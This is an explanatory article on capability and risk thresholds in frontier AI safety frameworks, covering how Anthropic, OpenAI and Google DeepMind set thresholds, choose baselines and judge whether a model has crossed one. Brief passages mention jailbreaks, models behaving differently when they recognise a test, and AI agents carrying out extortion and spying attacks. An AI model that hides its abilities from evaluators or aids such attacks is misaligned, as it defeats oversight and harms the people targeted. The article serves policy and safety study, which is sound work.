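# Capability and risk thresholds in AI safety frameworks, and whether they shape what developers train and release

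## What are thresholds in AI safety frameworks, and what are they meant to do?

An AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI models explains how it will test them for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. The risks include help with building biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Most frameworks contain thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, described in advance, at which the developer promises to strengthen its protections, delay a release or stop work on the model.

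Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, adopted the first such framework on 19 September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy drew on work by the researcher Paul Christiano and by ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR published its own account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week later. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

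Most other large developers made their promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep its risks below the thresholds. These commitments were voluntary, and legal duties came later. Four more companies have since signed, and in December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI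 Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

### Compute, risk and capability

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a briefing from the industry's own association, compares the three quantities on which a developer can set a threshold.

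A compute threshold is a cutoff in the amount of computation used to train a model. For instance, a rule might require dangerous-capability tests for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training compute is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it is a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms let small models do what once took large ones, so a fixed cutoff misses some risky models while requiring evaluators to test many large, harmless ones. The Forum would use compute as a first filter at most.

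A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, usually expressed as a likelihood and a severity. Aviation regulators set one when they cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. An AI equivalent might be a ceiling of one in a million per year on the chance that a model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. Nobody can yet estimate that chance reliably, because AI has no long record of accidents and no well-understood list of ways to fail. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified a severity but no probability, defining a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have occurred without the model.

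A capability threshold describes something a model can do. A model reaches the first threshold listed in the table of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it can significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.

Frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which the Forum explains as a compromise. Capability is more closely tied to harm than computation is, and testers can check it more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* that these thresholds rest on the presumption that a given capability poses an unacceptable risk unless protective measures are in place. The actual risk also depends on who can use the model and for what. Some thresholds reflect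 this. For example, Anthropic's 2026 table has a row for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a model could reach that row partly because a company started to use it differently.

### One model, from training to release

A threshold has little effect until the developer commits to how it will respond when a model reaches it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains this kind of promise, called an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not ready. The paper's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction.

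Before training starts, the developer writes down a threshold and a response. The model reaches the threshold if its coaching would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing such a weapon. The developer may then release the model only if even determined users reliably fail to get this coaching from it. The developer must also protect the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them.

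The developer then trains the model, testing it both along the way and at the end, since a half-finished model may already be worth stealing. The ideal test would compare two groups of motivated amateurs trying to build the weapon, one with the model's help and the other with only search engines and textbooks. The difference in their success would be the model's uplift. Nobody can safely run that experiment. The developer can instead ask people to carry out harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the common method when the primer appeared. Either way, testers have to try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with a better one, extra tools or further training.

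The developer then compares the model's results with the threshold. The questions are easier than the real job, so if the model does badly on them, the developer can conclude that it is well short of the threshold and release it with the usual protections. A good result is harder to interpret. It means that the model might be able to guide an amateur through the laboratory work, but does not prove that it can. Developers can allow for this with a buffer, applying the safeguards when a model comes near the threshold instead of waiting for proof that it has crossed.

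Suppose the imagined developer does that. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen questions and answers. It brings in a red team to attack these protections and look for jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. It also tightens security around the model's weights, because anyone who has them can undo the refusal training.

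Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decide whether to release the model. If the red team could not get past the safeguards and the weights are secure, the developer releases the imagined model. Otherwise, it holds the model back. In the Carnegie Endowment's version, the developer should not even store the model until it can protect it, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

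The most common terms refer to different steps in this sequence. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) are capability thresholds, each defined as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. METR lists CCLs for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are also capability thresholds, but they determine when safeguards are required as well. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development, whether or not it plans a release. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), such as ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3, are sets of safeguards, modelled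 loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. People also speak of "an ASL-3 model", meaning one whose abilities call for ASL-3 safeguards. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped that promise in 2026.

### What the first authors hoped for

The people behind the first frameworks wanted thresholds to work on the developer itself, on its rivals and eventually on governments.

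Looking back, Anthropic (2026) wrote that a threshold was meant to be an "internal forcing function" within the company. If a new model cannot launch until certain safeguards exist, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to want the safeguards, including people who would otherwise see them as someone else's project. Anthropic's 2023 announcement similarly argued that having to solve safety problems before scaling further would give the company an incentive to solve them. METR put more weight on planning. A developer that has to say which abilities would be too dangerous for its current protections must also work out which protections it lacks and which tests matter most. The Carnegie Endowment adds that a company that expects a dangerous ability in a certain number of years can budget now for the security and misuse protections it will need by then.

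Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safeguards because they cannot sell more capable models without them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. METR saw that cautious companies might instead slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and it suggested an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer could keep scaling if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a milder version, under which the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and say publicly that it is making the adjustment.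 Such clauses are a reasonable defence against being the only company to stop, but they also make a developer's thresholds less binding when its competitors ignore theirs.

Anthropic hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, governments and other companies could be brought to agree on a response. It would apply its own safeguards, then show them the evidence and argue that they should act too. It expected that no single company could provide some of the later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states. This account dates from 2026. In its more modest 2023 announcement, Anthropic hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers". METR's proposal was more explicit at the time. It presented voluntary frameworks as practice for regulation, a way to find out which tests and protections work and to train people whom regulators could later hire.

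If-then commitments appealed partly because people could support them without agreeing on how soon dangerous models would arrive. Someone who expects none for decades can sign the same commitment as someone who expects them next year, because they expect to have to do little beyond testing until then. METR said this depended on the tests being accurate enough, and acknowledged that the science was very new and might lead to missed warnings or constant false alarms. It also wrote that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks and were no substitute for regulation. METR reworded that passage in October 2023 after readers worried that the original could give the opposite impression.

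### When a threshold shapes a decision

To ask whether any of this happened, one needs a way to say how much a threshold changed. The effects run from weak to strong:

1. A label only. The developer records that a model has reached a threshold and does nothing differently.
2. Added safeguards. The model goes out on schedule with protections it would otherwise have lacked, such as a classifier for questions about pathogens.
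3. Restricted access. Only vetted users get the model, or get its most dangerous functions.
4. Delay. The release, or the next stage of training, waits until the safeguards are ready.
5. No release, or a halt to training.

The order reflects what happens to the model, which may not match the expense to the developer. A company could spend a year building the classifiers it needs to release a model on time, but lose only a week by delaying the release. A developer can also withhold a model from the public while its own staff use it every day, which is why METR's proposal counted internal use as deployment. Under that proposal, a developer that could not stop a model from helping with bioweapons should not let its own employees use it either.

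A decision can also coincide with a threshold by accident, since companies hold models back for other reasons, such as high running costs, disappointing test results or legal concerns. The threshold is more likely to have caused the decision if the developer had written down the response beforehand, gave something up by carrying it out, and would probably not have done so otherwise.

Writing the response down beforehand matters because a company can always say afterwards that its decision followed the policy. Frameworks differ a good deal in how specific they are about the response. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Google DeepMind's first version did not specify which safeguards went with which CCL and left the company to choose case by case, so almost any response would have been consistent with it. A decision also has to be compared with the version in force when the company made it. Anthropic's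 policy, for example, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

Keeping a promise is stronger evidence that a policy influenced a developer when it requires something new and expensive. In its first policy, Anthropic said the ASL-2 measures were its current standards and overlapped significantly with promises it had already made to the White House, so meeting them could show very little about the policy's influence. It expected "difficult, binding constraints" from the ASL-3 security standard and from the rule against deploying a model until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. Meeting those requirements at real expense would be stronger evidence.

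The hardest question is what would have happened without the threshold, because nobody can observe it. Indirect evidence includes how a rival without the same threshold handled a comparable model, how the same developer handled earlier models, and whether some other pressure would have been enough to produce the same decision. Even a pause would not settle the question, because a developer may pause when its policy does not require it. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks this appropriate.

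A threshold may have had an effect even if it did not delay a release. If the planning argument is right, a developer that sees a threshold coming builds the safeguards early and releases the model on time. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying it had to "greatly ramp up hiring" in security and other safety teams to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. This is the company's own account, but one would expect this kind of effect to appear in budgets and staffing long before it appeared in a release date.

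## How do developers choose where to set a threshold?

Regulators of older industries usually decide how much risk the public should have to bear, and engineers then work out how to keep an aircraft or a reactor within that limit. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use such examples to ask whether AI developers could choose their thresholds in the same way. At the time, companies had named capabilities they considered too dangerous but had not said how much risk they would accept, so it was unclear whether their thresholds kept the risk acceptable.

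### From a tolerable risk to a capability

A developer following their recommendation first states how much risk it will tolerate. Its analysts then build a risk model, which describes how an AI system's abilities could lead to the harm in question. They use it to set the threshold at the capability where the risk would exceed the limit, and to identify the safeguards that would then be required to bring the risk back under it. US nuclear regulators already use risk limits in this indirect way, to determine which safety measures are adequate. Other industries more commonly compare an estimate of the risk directly with the limit before each big decision.

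Setting the limit is partly a moral and political choice. Someone has to decide which harms count, how to weigh them against the technology's benefits, how much the cost of prevention should matter, and how to handle uncertainty. US oil and gas operators, for example, have to meet stricter limits in places with vulnerable people, such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to make these choices for AI.

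They see several advantages in a stated limit. It gives a company a reason to act on its own risk estimates, and makes it harder to decide, once a profitable model is ready, that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable. It helps the company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. It also lets the company avoid committing to particular safeguards too early, since it can use whatever keeps the risk under the limit.

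The main objection to risk thresholds remains that risk estimates are unreliable. A general-purpose model has a huge number of good and bad uses, and a company that must stay below a risk threshold has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model. They also recommend weighing other considerations at both stages, so that no decision depends on a single unreliable estimate. If estimates improve, companies could use risk thresholds more directly.

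### An invented example

To illustrate the method with made-up numbers, suppose people make five attempts a year at a mass-casualty attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years on average. If a new model doubles the chance of success to 0.2%, the expected number rises to 0.01 a year, so the model adds 0.005 expected successes a year.

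If society will tolerate at most 0.0001 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 10,000 years, the developer's safeguards must reduce the number the model adds from 0.005 a year to 0.0001, a cut of 98%. If there are fifty attempts a year instead of five, the same model adds 0.05 successful attacks a year, and the safeguards must stop 99.8% of them.

| Attempts a year | Chance of success without the model | Successes a year added when the chance doubles | Share of the added risk that safeguards must stop |
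|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.0005 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.005 | 98% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 99.8% |

The capability threshold "doubles an attacker's chance of success" is the same in all three rows, but the corresponding risk varies by a factor of a hundred. The number of attempts might also depend on the model. If easier attacks tempted five more people a year to try, there would be ten attempts, each with a 0.2% chance of success. The model would then add 0.015 successes a year, and the safeguards would have to stop 99.3%. An experiment with volunteers could not detect this effect, because it measures how well people do once they have decided to try.

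To turn the limit into a capability, the analysts need to know where the 0.1% comes from. Suppose an attacker has to plan the attack, make the weapon and release it, with a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, which gives a 0.1% chance overall. A model that doubles the chance of success at the planning step doubles the chance of the whole attack succeeding. Without any safeguards, an addition of 0.0001 over five attempts allows the chance per attempt to rise only from 0.1% to 0.102%, so the model may raise the chance of planning successfully only from 10% to 10.2%. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial would need more than 300,000 people in each group to detect that difference.

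The method, if applied strictly, would set this threshold at a level that no test could detect. A developer could instead set it at a measurable level, such as a doubling, but would then have to either apply some safeguards before it could measure any uplift or accept more risk than it had said it would.

The steps also show why a knowledgeable model may add little risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a briefing based on discussions among companies and biosecurity experts, notes that information alone may not get an attacker into a laboratory or provide dangerous materials. Better planning does not help someone who has no chance of making the weapon. The Forum recommends testing a model on the bottlenecks, which include thinking up a threat, acquiring materials and equipment, designing and formulating the weapon, and releasing it. It also recommends testing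 whether the model can carry out biological research on its own. The Forum says no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the right combination of evidence remains unclear.

### Who gets help, and to do what

Developers also have to choose which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the capability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, new in the sense that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of around 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on a separate list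 for further research, partly because testing involves classified information. Because the capability must be measurable, even a serious danger can lack a threshold if it is hard to test.

The Forum found that six companies had adopted slight variations of the same biological threshold. A model reaches it if, compared with other available resources, the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological weapons. Companies agree less about cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Several companies described capabilities, Meta described outcomes and attack scenarios, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without specifying a threshold.

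The table lists the thresholds of the three developers that matter most in the later record. The Anthropic wording is from July 2026 and the OpenAI wording is from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version, but the company was still applying the April 2025 thresholds in September 2026. Google DeepMind's biological wording is from May 2025, and its cyber wording is from version 3.0 of its framework.

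| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Develop and use a new weapon, with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
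| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or take a regulated or new biological threat through full engineering or synthesis | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Someone with few resources | Become substantially more able to cause mass casualties | Not stated |
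| OpenAI, cyber, High | Nobody in particular | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable vulnerabilities | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody in particular | Attack many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Not stated |
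| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | Carry out high-impact attacks that add expected harm on a severe scale | Not stated |
| Anthropic, automated research | The developer | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | For the pace, the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Every OpenAI researcher | Work as if each had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
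| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | The developer | Have a superhuman AI research scientist, or improve models a generation at a time in one-fifth of the usual time for several months | For the speed, progress in 2024 |

The biological thresholds are similar, but they leave open how much help a model must give to cross them. The help must be "significant" for Anthropic and Google DeepMind and "meaningful" for OpenAI. If 10% of novices in a trial completed a difficult laboratory task with a search engine and 15% completed it with a model, one company might call the difference significant and another might not, and neither would have broken its own framework. The Forum acknowledges that developers have to use judgement and that this makes their results hard to compare. It suggests that the industry agree on a definition.

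Thresholds also depend on who the model helps. Microsoft's 2025 framework classes someone with a science or engineering education as a medium-skilled actor, while OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. So two companies could both say that a model helps "low-skilled" people and mean different people. Some definitions also require the help to work reliably. Amazon's 2025 threshold was a model that would let a non-specialist "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, which is harder to reach than a threshold that only requires the model to improve their chances.

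OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold mostly describes what a model can do alone. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restated the threshold in almost the same words, in connection with the company's new model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave a simpler version, describing a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every stage. The original threshold is narrower in places. For instance, it concerns critical systems and requires exploits "of all severity levels". Readers of the simpler version could reasonably think a weaker model would meet the threshold.

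Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is closer to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it does not give a figure for "severe scale". Anthropic's 2026 table has no row for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that Anthropic covers them in a separate compliance document that sorts AI-enabled attacks into tiers of risk.

Thresholds for AI research have the most precise numbers. Anthropic regards its threshold as met if models could replace its whole research staff at no more than five times the human cost, or if AI doubles the speed of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The speed test in OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold acceleration over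 2024, such as making an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. A smaller acceleration would therefore meet Anthropic's speed test, although the two companies use different baselines.

### The choice of baseline

Uplift means help relative to a baseline. For biology, OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Amazon compared its models with other publicly available research and tools, a baseline that moves whenever a rival releases a better model.

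The argument for a moving baseline is that a developer should be held responsible for the risk its own model adds. If anyone can download a rival's model and get the same help, withholding another model does little to protect people. Comparing the model with a world without AI would count help that attackers already have, and could lead a company to give up a useful product while barely reducing the danger.

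The objection to measuring each model against the best one already available is that small increases add up. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the previous best, and the threshold is a doubling. No release ever reaches the threshold, but by the fourth, the chance of success is 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, times what it was at the start. A developer with a fixed baseline would count that fourth model as crossing the threshold. When there are several developers, each can cite the others' models as the reason its own makes little difference, and together they can raise the risk substantially without anyone crossing a threshold.

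The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem a "shifting goalpost". A moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in what models can do when society may need to respond. The Forum also thinks a fixed year may be too inflexible to last, because the risk from other sources changes, and it does not choose between a moving baseline and a fixed one. A fixed year also causes practical trouble, because researchers who want a control group with 2021 tools now have to stop its members from using search engines that answer questions with AI.

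Anthropic's Risk Reports must now acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rival models. If that small addition is a major part of the case for going ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The company can still accept a high absolute risk under these rules.

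The choice of baseline matters just as much for AI research. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools keep it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than last year. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not consider its threshold for accelerating progress crossed in this case, because the trend might continue as before and the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. This is a sensible way to look for a runaway process, but it means a company could owe half its progress to AI without crossing the threshold by this route.

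### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that many current cyber thresholds rely on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. That evidence is changing quickly. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work of a spying campaign by itself. An attacker's own skill is no longer a good guide to how sophisticated the attack can be, which is a problem for any threshold defined by the skill of the person getting help.

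Jackson and colleagues propose modelling the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows from each quantity to the ones it affects. The probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it, and analysts can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. They apply the method to phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. They break the problem into parts that researchers can measure, such as how realistic and personal the messages are, how much of the attack is automated, and how well countermeasures work.

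A hypothetical example shows how a test result can change a risk estimate. Suppose 4% of recipients fall for an ordinary phishing message, and 8% would fall for messages from a model that can write convincing personal ones. Analysts think a new model has a 50% chance of having this ability, so they expect a rate of 6%. The model then passes a test that a capable model passes 90% of the time and a weaker one passes 30% of the time. The probability that it has the ability rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, and the expected rate rises to 7%.

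The analysts can then add email filters to the network. For example, ordinary phishing might have succeeded with 2% of the people criminals wrote to when filters blocked half of all phishing messages. If better filters now block three-quarters, the rate would still be 2% even with a model that certainly has the ability. A risk threshold would reflect this improvement, unlike a threshold based only on the model's capability.

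Jackson and colleagues do not propose a specific threshold, and a network alone could not determine one, because someone still has to decide how much phishing is tolerable. Phishing is also a favourable case for this method, because criminals send phishing messages every day and analysts can check some of their probabilities against experience. Attacks that shut down a country's power supply are so rare that a network for them would depend much more on expert guesses. Researchers could still use it to find which guesses affect the result most, and test those first.

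### Words or numbers

A verbal threshold lets people agree on a response without agreeing on the risk. In the invented attack example, the safeguards needed to stop anywhere from 80% to 99.8% of the added risk, depending on uncheckable guesses about attackers. People who disagree about those guesses might still agree that a model able to coach a novice through making a biological weapon needs strong protection. Verbal thresholds also last longer than particular tests. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger point, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science could not support such a precise margin. The company says even its detailed threshold for automated research has "proven difficult to operationalize".

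One argument for numerical thresholds is that verbal ones leave more to the judgment of the company applying them. A developer that wants to release a model can decide that the model's uplift is not quite "significant", and outsiders have no fixed standard to check that decision against. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds that include uncertainty, so that developers can tell when they are getting close to one.

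As a compromise, some companies put numbers on capabilities but not on the probability of an attack. Magic, a small AI developer, set one of its cyber thresholds at a model that cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, either for finding unknown software flaws or for breaking critical infrastructure. Meta's threshold covers automatically finding and using flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, for far less than the black-market price. Testers can investigate whether a model meets thresholds like these without knowing how many attackers there are.

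In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests as a basis for capability thresholds that developers could share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Like a compute threshold, perplexity also indicates how capable a model is in general but not whether it can help someone build a weapon.

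Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework gives a tolerable probability of catastrophe. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expresses the risk threshold in words, recommending that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. An outsider who learned that a developer's safeguards stopped 98% of the added risk could not tell from that wording whether this was enough. A developer could keep its verbal threshold and publish the numbers behind it, including the number of attempts it expects, the success rate it assumes and the added risk it would accept.

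## How does a developer decide that a model has crossed a threshold?

Developers gather several kinds of evidence, put them in a written report and leave the decision to a few senior people, because no test score can show by itself that a model has crossed a threshold such as significantly helping a novice to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes one such procedure step by step. The company followed this version until February 2026 and has since rewritten its thresholds, but its later assessments use many of the same kinds of test.

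### From screening to decision

Full testing is slow, so Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. This meant that its results on automated tests in risky areas had improved as much as they would with four times the effective compute. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both quadruples it. A model also needed a new assessment after six months of improvements in prompting, tools and further training, which can make an existing model more capable. Anthropic counted in months because it had no better way to measure these gains. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, ordered an assessment.

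For AI research, Anthropic also set an early-warning level below the thresholds. A model reached it by doing, without help, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could not do these tasks could hardly replace a researcher, so Anthropic would treat failure as ruling out both of its AI research thresholds. If a model succeeded, the company would start testing for the full thresholds, and by then it aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. An early warning is useful only if the developer can finish preparing before models advance from the lower level to the upper one.

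A full assessment started with threat models, which describe who might cause harm, how, and which difficult step the model would have to make easier. Anthropic had to argue convincingly that it had not overlooked an important one. Its testers then designed tests of the relevant skills and checked that low scores reflected the model's ability rather than a fault in the tests. They also forecast how much scores would rise before the next round, because users might find better ways to use the model after its release. The company wanted to finish within about a month.

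The results depend heavily on elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's abilities. An attacker might jailbreak a model or steal its weights, so Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Testers give the model search and specialist tools, study where it fails and rewrite their prompts. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 bases its assessment on the highest scores from any of several versions saved during training. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work) as with the standard one. Testing with only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated the model, and a better scaffold might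 reveal still more ability. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes all these results less certain.

Some evidence has to come from tests that involve people. In expert red-teaming for biology, biodefence specialists work through dangerous scenarios with the model and judge how useful it is, while uplift trials need volunteers. Both methods took so long for Opus 4.6 that Anthropic ran them on a version from earlier in training, then used automated tests to check that the released model had comparable abilities. OpenAI can now improve its models without a major training run, so it also uses a growing set of automated tests to keep up, and has experts conduct "deep dives" to check that those tests measure the right things.

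At Anthropic, the teams that tested Opus 4.6 summarised their findings in a Capability Report. Another internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, independently criticised the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the decision. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy required them to share a decision to deploy, along with the report and the feedback, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but it did not require the board's approval.

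OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. From these, the group estimates the residual risk and can recommend to the company's leaders release, further testing or stronger protections. At both companies, the people who decide are also responsible for the business, so commercial pressure could affect their judgement.

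### Ruling out and ruling in

Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. A model that fails one lacks a skill it would need to be dangerous, so it is below the threshold, but a model that passes might still lack something else it would need.

Such a test becomes less informative as more models below the threshold pass it. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and that any model beyond the threshold would pass the test. If the model fails, they can conclude that it has not crossed. If it passes, their conclusion depends on how often models below the threshold also pass. If 10% of them do, the probability that the new model has crossed rises from 20% to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.08), or 71%. If general progress increases that share to 90%, the probability rises only to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.72), or 22%. The test is then saturated, because nearly every new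 model passes, and a pass barely changes the experts' estimate.

A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. It sets a higher standard, requiring the model to succeed consistently at tasks where success would itself be worrying. Anthropic does not treat a pass as decisive. Its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive consider the result along with the other evidence.

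The biology tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, show how much of this evidence has saturated. The model scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.59, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Another test concerns the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. The model produced workable designs for seven of ten pathogens, and Anthropic's lowest level of concern starts at all ten. The company is not confident that differences on this test carry over to the real world. It concluded that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the threshold for known biological weapons.

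### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic described this situation in February 2026 as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. When the company wrote its thresholds, it had expected them to be much clearer.

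Under version 2.2 of the policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and apply the stricter safeguards. Anthropic expected that this precautionary activation might continue for a long time for models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold but that it could not rule out. It first used the ASL-3 safeguards on this basis in May 2025. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026 when it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

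The rule makes sense because proof of danger may come too late, perhaps only after an attack. It also gives the developer a reason to improve its tests, since better evidence might show that it can safely relax its protections. But the rule can impose unnecessary safeguards, such as classifiers that block legitimate biologists. It also does little to persuade others. Anthropic found that its uncertainty made a weak case for rival companies and governments to act.

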